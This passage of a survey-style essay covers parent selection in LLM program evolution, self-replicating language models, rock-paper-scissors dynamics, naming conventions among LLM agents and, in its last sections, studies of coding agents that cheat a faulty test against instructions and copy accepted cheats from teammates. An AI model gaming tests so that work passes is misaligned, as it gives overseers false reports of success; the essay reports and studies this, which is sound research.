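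ShinkaEvolve can also favour parents with few offspring. It chooses parents in proportion to a weight, which is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the program's score, multiplied by 1/(1 + n), where n is the program's number of offspring so far. A program that scores far above the median but has nine offspring has a weight of about 0.1. A median program with no offspring has a weight of 0.5, so it is about five times as likely to be the next parent. This is negative frequency dependence applied to a program's own offspring. In the developers' ablations on circle packing, the rule did better than random choice and greedy search.

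GEPA, a system for evolving prompts that Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps every candidate that has the best score on at least one task. It chooses parents from this group, favoring those that lead on more tasks. A candidate that does well on only a few tasks can therefore survive despite a poor average, which protects the strategies whose loss lowers pass@k. The developers found that this worked better than always choosing the candidate with the best average. On a problem with a single score, such as packing circles into a square, only the top program qualifies, and the rule becomes greedy search.

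Some searches occasionally pick a parent at random. *Code evolution for link prediction in complex networks* (2026) does this 1% of the time and uses ten islands for the first 200 programs, explicitly to prevent a monopoly. Low-scoring programs kept appearing after the islands merged, but that alone does not show that they used different methods.

Few papers on these systems report how variety changes during a search. An exception is *DarwinTOD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a dialogue system that evolves a bank of written strategies. The system picks strategies at random but favors high scorers, gives newer ones a bonus, merges similar ones and discards the weakest. These steps did not prevent convergence. Entropy in the bank rose and then fell, while the strategies became more alike. The ablations tested only the effect on quality. Choosing strategies at random regardless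 of score lowered a combined measure of task success and wording from 117.3 to 111.8, and never discarding any lowered it to 109.5.

### Comparisons with simpler searches

*RankEvolve* justifies its archive by saying that a search always starting from the best program would quickly stagnate. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. They started with greedy search and added the parts of OpenEvolve in stages, generating the same number of programs for every design. Their 30 designs, including some based on tree search, covered all 12 pairings of four models with three mathematical problems.

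- Choosing among several top programs instead of only the best gave no clear improvement on any combination.
- Choosing a parent at random from the whole history 20% of the time gave the best overall result of all the designs. However, the advantage was no longer significant after a correction for the number of designs (p = 0.68).
- The full OpenEvolve design, with its grid, islands and extra example programs, ranked last. When Gupta and colleagues resampled the greedy runs, it beat greedy search on most of the combinations only 3% of the time.

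Each result was the best of five independent runs, so greedy search had five lineages and gained some of the benefit of islands. The runs were also short, with 160 to 1,600 programs each, while FunSearch used about a million samples. The experiment shows that devices such as islands can waste effort in a short search, but a longer search might need them more.

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, reached a similar conclusion with a greedy method that draws up to 512 edits of the best program in each round. It set a record among published methods for packing 26 circles into a square and beat AlphaEvolve's result on a problem about overlapping functions. On the second problem, Beck and colleagues also tried using several top programs as parents, adding random parents, adding parents chosen for being dissimilar, and keeping 64 separate subpopulations. All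 four changes lowered the score, but they were tested only on that problem, with three runs per method.

Their greedy search accepts a new program that ties with the current best, which helps it explore because it can drift among equally good programs until one leads to an improvement. Large batches also help, because 512 edits of one program may include several different methods.

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) goes further by keeping a single champion program, with no database or islands. Its search broke ten circle-packing records at a cost of $28.

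Oved and colleagues compared evolutionary search with no evolution at all. Their baseline asked the model for 8,000 programs from the task description alone. An evolutionary prompt also contains earlier programs, so each attempt costs about six times as many tokens. With equal numbers of tokens and the invalid programs removed, three evolutionary systems had these advantages over independent sampling:

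| Task | Score relative to independent sampling |
|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 1.23 to 1.28 |
| Planning data transfers | 0.99 to 1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.01 to 1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02 to 1.04 |
| Scheduling requests to a language model | 1.00 |

The evolutionary runs were still improving when the comparison's token budget ran out, so these figures may understate their advantage. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a baseline between the two, which gives the model earlier programs to build on, chosen at random from those that ran successfully rather than by score.

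The Heilbronn problem stands out in both comparisons. It asks for an arrangement of points that makes the smallest triangle formed by any three as large as possible. In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, random parents helped two of the four models on this problem. It was also the only problem on which the full OpenEvolve design clearly beat greedy search for any model. Oved and colleagues suggest that good solutions to it need a long series of improvements. A search can then get stuck at many points, which makes alternative parents more useful.

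Variety between runs may help more than variety within one run. Gupta and colleagues simulated a search that starts 12 runs with different designs and keeps five after a quarter of the normal length, two after half and one after three quarters. This uses as much computation as five full runs. Its average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five greedy runs and 84.54% for five complete runs with different designs. Like FunSearch's resets, the method keeps several lineages at first and removes the low-scoring ones later, when scores are more informative.

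All these comparisons measured the best score, so they don't show which searches preserved more methods. They suggest that a wide choice of parents helps little if the model keeps making the same kinds of change. Several 2026 systems focus instead on how the model generates new programs. *TurboEvolve* (2026) tries to get more useful candidates from each request to the model and brings in solutions from outside the search. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) keeps islands and archives but has an agent run its own experiments before submitting a program. *The Little Scientist* (2026) drops islands and argues that testing different hypotheses provides enough variety.

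### When harmful changes accumulate

In program search, a database stores good programs unchanged, and a fixed model outside the database writes edited copies. A harmful edit therefore produces one bad program and leaves its parent intact. The search loses this protection if the program being edited also does the editing and the loop keeps only the latest version.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own source code. It keeps an archive of working versions, any of which can become the next parent. In one ablation, the agent improved much less when it had no archive and always modified its latest version. A bad edit can make the agent worse at editing itself, so this result shows the value of being able to return to an earlier version. Greedy search can also do this because it keeps its best program, so the ablation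 is weaker evidence for the value of keeping many different versions.

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) removed the safeguard completely. Each organism was a tiny language model with 10,761 weights that output a program and a table of instructions. The program copied the weights, changed some of them at random and saved the result as a child. The table contained instructions for a simple game in which an agent catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. An organism's fitness was multiplied by 1.2 for every trial its table handled correctly, and was zero if its copying program failed.

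Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 organisms at each of four mutation rates. At the highest rate, each weight had a one in 10,000 chance of changing, so about two thirds of the children carried at least one change. Most of these populations died out. Geneticists call this *mutational meltdown*, in which harmful mutations accumulate faster than selection removes them, until too few offspring can reproduce. Drift can eliminate the last undamaged copies in a small population, so meltdown can occur even below the error threshold. In this experiment, the copying code took up 1,430 of the output's 2,030 bytes, and most mutations that had any effect damaged it.

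Twelve populations at this rate survived because they stopped evolving. In each of them, a mutation had turned part of the line that changes the weights into a comment, so every child was an exact copy. If two thirds of the children carry changes and a quarter of those cannot reproduce, an organism that copies itself exactly has about 20% more viable offspring, the same advantage it would get from one more correct trial. Hintze then ran 80 more populations in which exact copies had a fitness of zero, and all of them died out.

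Lower mutation rates slowed the decline but produced little progress. At every rate, the surviving organisms improved on average from 50% to only 57–60% of trials, and no population came close to a perfect table.

In another experiment, each organism passed on a text used to train its child, instead of its weights. Hintze first selected parents only for how quickly they could be copied. A mutant that barely trained its child was very fast, and it supplied 99 of the 100 parents in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population was extinct one generation later. When Hintze selected for viable offspring instead, two useful mutations spread through a population of 100, and the share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations.

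Progress on the game was much faster when mutation mainly affected the table. Hintze gave one lineage of these text-copying organisms a routine that varied the table's 64 letters and left the rest of the text to be copied as accurately as possible. The lineage reached a perfect score after 107 steps. FunSearch similarly has the model rewrite only the critical function and keeps the surrounding code fixed. But Hintze's routine was itself part of the inherited text, and selection did not protect it. At step 97, it mutated and could no longer write three of the twelve letters that the table uses.

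## Agents that compete with or copy one another

In most program searches, a program's score does not depend on which other programs exist. In a game, other agents act as the evaluator, so a strategy's fitness changes when they change what they do. This frequency dependence can preserve or destroy variety, depending on the game.

### Rock, paper, scissors

Let a, b and c be the shares of rock, scissors and paper in a large population, with a payoff of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so its fitness is b − c. The average fitness is zero, because every win is someone else's loss. The replicator equation becomes

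da/dt = a(b − c), db/dt = b(c − a), dc/dt = c(a − b).

When rock is common, paper spreads, then scissors, then rock again. If a, b and c are the shares of rock, scissors and paper, the growth rate of the product abc is the sum of their growth rates, (b − c) + (c − a) + (a − b), which is zero. The product stays constant, so the population circles along a closed loop. If it starts with 50% rock, 25% scissors and 25% paper, every share swings between 19% and 50% forever. Under fitness sharing, the shares would return to an even split.

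In a finite population, chance moves the shares from one loop to another. Dobrinevski and Frey (2010), in *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models*, show that the product of the shares shrinks on average at a rate of 3/N, where N is the population size. A smaller product means a wider loop, on which some strategy regularly comes close to extinction. With N = 200, the expected product halves in about the time of four small loops. If rock dies out, scissors beat paper and only scissors remain. In a simulation of 200 individuals by Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006), reported in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, the shares spiralled outwards until one strategy was left.

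The average time to extinction is proportional to the population size N, as in neutral drift. If the shares tended to return to a balance point, that time would grow exponentially with N. They do tend to return in rock-paper-scissors when a win adds more to the payoff than a loss subtracts, but according to *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), this kind of game can behave differently below a critical population size.

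If the three strategies beat their victims at different rates, the slowest is the most likely to take over. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014) calls this the "law of the weakest".

Learners that take finite steps can spiral outwards even without randomness. Suppose each round multiplies a strategy's share by e^(ηf), where f is its fitness and η the step size, and then rescales the shares to sum to one. The multipliers cancel in abc, the product of the three shares, but the rescaling divides that product by a number greater than 1 unless the shares are exactly even. The product therefore shrinks each round as the shares move away from an even split.

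### A gradient for changing opponents

The ordinary softmax gradient promotes rare actions slowly, as it did with bandit arms, because it multiplies each action's update by the action's probability pᵢ. In a game, this delays the learner whenever a change in the opponent's behaviour makes a rare action the best reply. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) removes pᵢ from the update. The resulting rule, also called Neural Replicator Dynamics (NeuRD), changes the action's score by η(rᵢ − r̄) instead of ηpᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

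When each action has its own score, or logit, NeuRD's update is the natural gradient, which follows the replicator equation. In a neural network, NeuRD applies this update to the logits and uses the ordinary gradient to compute the change in the network's parameters.

Hennes and colleagues illustrate the difference with matching pennies, in which the learner wins 1 if it plays the same side as its opponent and loses 1 otherwise. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of T rounds and tails for the rest, so always playing tails would earn 0.2T. When the learner also has a third action that always loses, the ordinary gradient's regret grows in proportion to T, while the replicator rule's stays constant.

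We can reproduce this result with a calculation for small steps and a long game. Under the replicator rule, the logarithm of the ratio of tails to heads falls by 2 per unit of time in the first phase and rises by 2 in the second. The learner wins for 0.4T, loses for 0.4T while the ratio recovers, and wins for the last 0.2T. Its total is 0.2T, the same as it would get by always playing tails.

Under the ordinary gradient, the same logarithm falls at a rate of about 6t and later rises at about 4t, where t is the small probability of tails. The rates differ because two losing actions raise the score of heads in the first phase, but only tails lowers it in the second. Recovery therefore takes 1.5 times as long as the first phase, using all of the remaining 0.6T, and the learner ends with −0.2T. Without the third action, the two rates are equal and recovery takes only 0.4T.

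NeuRD is comparatively fast, but it still takes as long to stop playing heads as it took to learn to play it. Hennes and colleagues suggest capping the gap between logits to avoid numerical problems. A cap would also shorten recovery, because it gives every action a minimum probability.

The natural gradient can get stuck on a bad action. NeuRD reduces this risk by updating every action with an estimate of its value from a second network, but the estimate may be poor for an action the learner rarely tries.

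In rock-paper-scissors, the replicator equation's policy keeps circling, but its average over time approaches the even split, which no opponent can exploit. In a version with unequal payoffs, the ordinary gradient's average did not converge to the equilibrium. Hennes and colleagues also tested neural networks on two simplified poker games and a bidding game, reversing the rewards twice during training. NeuRD ended closer to equilibrium than the ordinary gradient in all three games. Averaging the networks over time would have been difficult, so the researchers added an entropy term that makes the current policy converge.

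### AlphaStar's league

Another way to avoid going in circles is to keep old strategies as opponents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, did this on a large scale with AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind system for a strategy game in which players build economies and armies. In plain self-play, an agent trains only against its current self, so it can forget how to beat a strategy that it no longer uses. AlphaStar instead trained in a *league*, to which agents regularly added frozen copies of themselves. It had three kinds of learner:

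- Main agents trained against themselves and all past players, and met the players they lost to more often.
- Main exploiters trained against the main agents to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters trained against all past players to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.

Three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. After adding a copy of itself to the league, an exploiter could return to its starting network, which had learned from human games. These resets brought back human strategies that training might have removed.

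An exploiter earns a high reward only while its target can't counter its strategy. As the main agents learn to counter it, the reward falls and a different attack earns more. The exploiter doesn't have to play well against anyone else, so the league can contain specialists that would lose most of their games against a wide range of opponents.

AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. In the published ablations, agents trained by plain self-play had nearly the same strength rating as agents trained on a mixture of self-play and past opponents, but they were worse at beating their own earlier versions. Adding the exploiters raised the rating. These results support keeping varied opponents, though they measure strength and forgetting rather than how many strategies any one agent still used.

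### Programs that fight every earlier champion

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to program search. In the game Core War, short programs share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. In each round, a language model evolves a new program to defeat the champions of earlier rounds. The search within a round uses a MAP-Elites grid, which sorts programs by how much memory they cover and how many parallel processes they start.

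They first evolved programs against one fixed opponent at a time. The opponents were 294 programs written by people. For 96% of these opponents, at least one evolved program won or tied. But the average evolved program won or tied against only 28% of them, so each search had produced a specialist.

Kumar and colleagues then ran 96 searches, each with a different starting program and many rounds. Champions from later rounds did better against human-written programs they had not competed against before. Champions from separate runs also became more alike in their scores against these opponents, but their code stayed as varied as before. The convergence was weak and appeared only as a statistical trend across many runs.

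Selection explains this convergence better than drift, because drift would have led separate runs to different winners. All the runs used the same language model, though, so a shared bias in its edits could have contributed. The measure of behaviour was a list of scores, and two programs can beat the same opponents by different methods. The result therefore shows that the runs converged towards similar all-round performance, but not that they collapsed onto one strategy.

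When each new program faced up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among champions fell by 77%. With a longer list, each new champion changes the set of opponents less, so the opponents act more like a fixed evaluator. This rewards generalists and reduces the advantage of strategies that beat only the latest champion. Variety within each search still helped, since replacing the grid with a single cell made the evolved programs worse.

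### Naming conventions

When agents are rewarded for making the same choice, popular choices earn more, much as popular answers do under majority voting. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* with groups of 24 copies of a language model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw its last five interactions, but the prompt did not mention a wider group.

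An agent that uses a name with share x earns an average of 100x − 50(1 − x) points, which is 40 points at a 60% share and 10 at a 40% share. Any lead tends to grow. Three of the four models agreed on one name within about 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

With equally good names, each should win equally often over many runs. Ashery and colleagues tested this with just two names, Q and M. Agents with no memory chose the two about equally often, but most groups settled on M. The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one name and added committed agents that always used the other:

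| Model | Runs that settled on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The bias towards M comes from how the models respond to their history. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M and then Q in two failed interactions chose M next 85% of the time. With the names swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. This asymmetry gives M a lead, which the reward for matching then enlarges. The Claude result is weaker evidence of bias, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

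The share of agents committed to an alternative that was needed to overturn a group's convention ranged from zero to two thirds. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started on convention Q switched to convention M without any committed agents. When there were fewer committed agents than needed, the rest of the group mostly kept its convention, so a better alternative might not spread from a few users.

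Critics argued that the models might be reproducing what they had learned about such games from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this overlooks the collective bias and the tipping points. The bias also appeared when the names were random six-character strings, so memorised preferences for particular names are unlikely to explain it.

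*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) measured how models respond to each possible history and used the results to simulate larger groups. In small groups, early luck often determined the winning name. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same name. With GPT-4o and one pair of names, the favoured name won 63% of runs in the smallest groups shown and 100% in the largest. The threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the names. In some cases, the group settled on the name that individual agents were initially less likely to choose.

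Larger populations slow the loss of variety in rock-paper-scissors, but among agents that conform to the majority, they only make the winner more predictable. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) also found that the majority's influence on an agent's opinion stayed the same or increased slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

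A convention can also be harmful. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on cheating, with 20,111 agents from six commercial models, mostly GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent worked on a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy a test and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these instructions and passed the faulty test.

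When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions, labelled accepted or rejected. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a separate experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, a single one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

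The 44% cheating rate with no cheat in view shows that some of the pressure came from the instructions. Team agents also read that a submission counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests. When agents working alone were given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent in each network always cheated. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first of two problems, when honest agents posted no warnings, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so having a cheating neighbour was not enough to make an agent cheat.

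### Reward or imitation?

The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, so no reward changed them, and cheating spread because agents read one another's code. Copying can still follow the replicator equation if agents copy others in proportion to their success, but then a rejected cheat should not spread. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

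Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may work as permission, or it may show the agent a method it would not have found. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the label matters. But 68% is still high, which suggests that the code itself has a large effect. A working cheat with no author or label also raised cheating among agents working alone, from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

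Agents may also respond to a reward they only expect. When six honest teammates had all failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated without having seen a cheat to copy, compared with none when the record was empty. Cheating therefore spreads through imitation, but agents are also more willing to cheat when they expect it to get their work accepted.

Vaid's problems are an extreme case because honest programs could never pass. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derive when a rare cheat spreads among passing programs if honest ones can pass too. Suppose each agent sees k passing programs, copies a cheat with probability θ if exactly one of them is a cheat, and solves the task honestly with probability u if none is. The cheat's share then changes at each step by a factor of about

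R = kθ/u.

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, the cheat fades if honest attempts succeed 80% of the time (R = 0.63) and spreads if they succeed 30% of the time (R = 1.67). In Hu and colleagues' experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats across the full set of tasks, but cheating persisted among several models on the hard ones. Hu and colleagues also ranked the models differently from Vaid. Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats often, while GPT-5.5 hardly ever did on its first attempt but cheated more after seeing test failures. One model's resistance to cheating in one set-up is therefore weak evidence about other versions or tasks.

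Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. When an honest teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record marked it as accepted. In the networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them.

How long the cheating habit lasts depends on what agents pass on. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A developer who trained the next model on accepted submissions would pass the cheat on more durably, and selection could then strengthen a habit that began with imitation.
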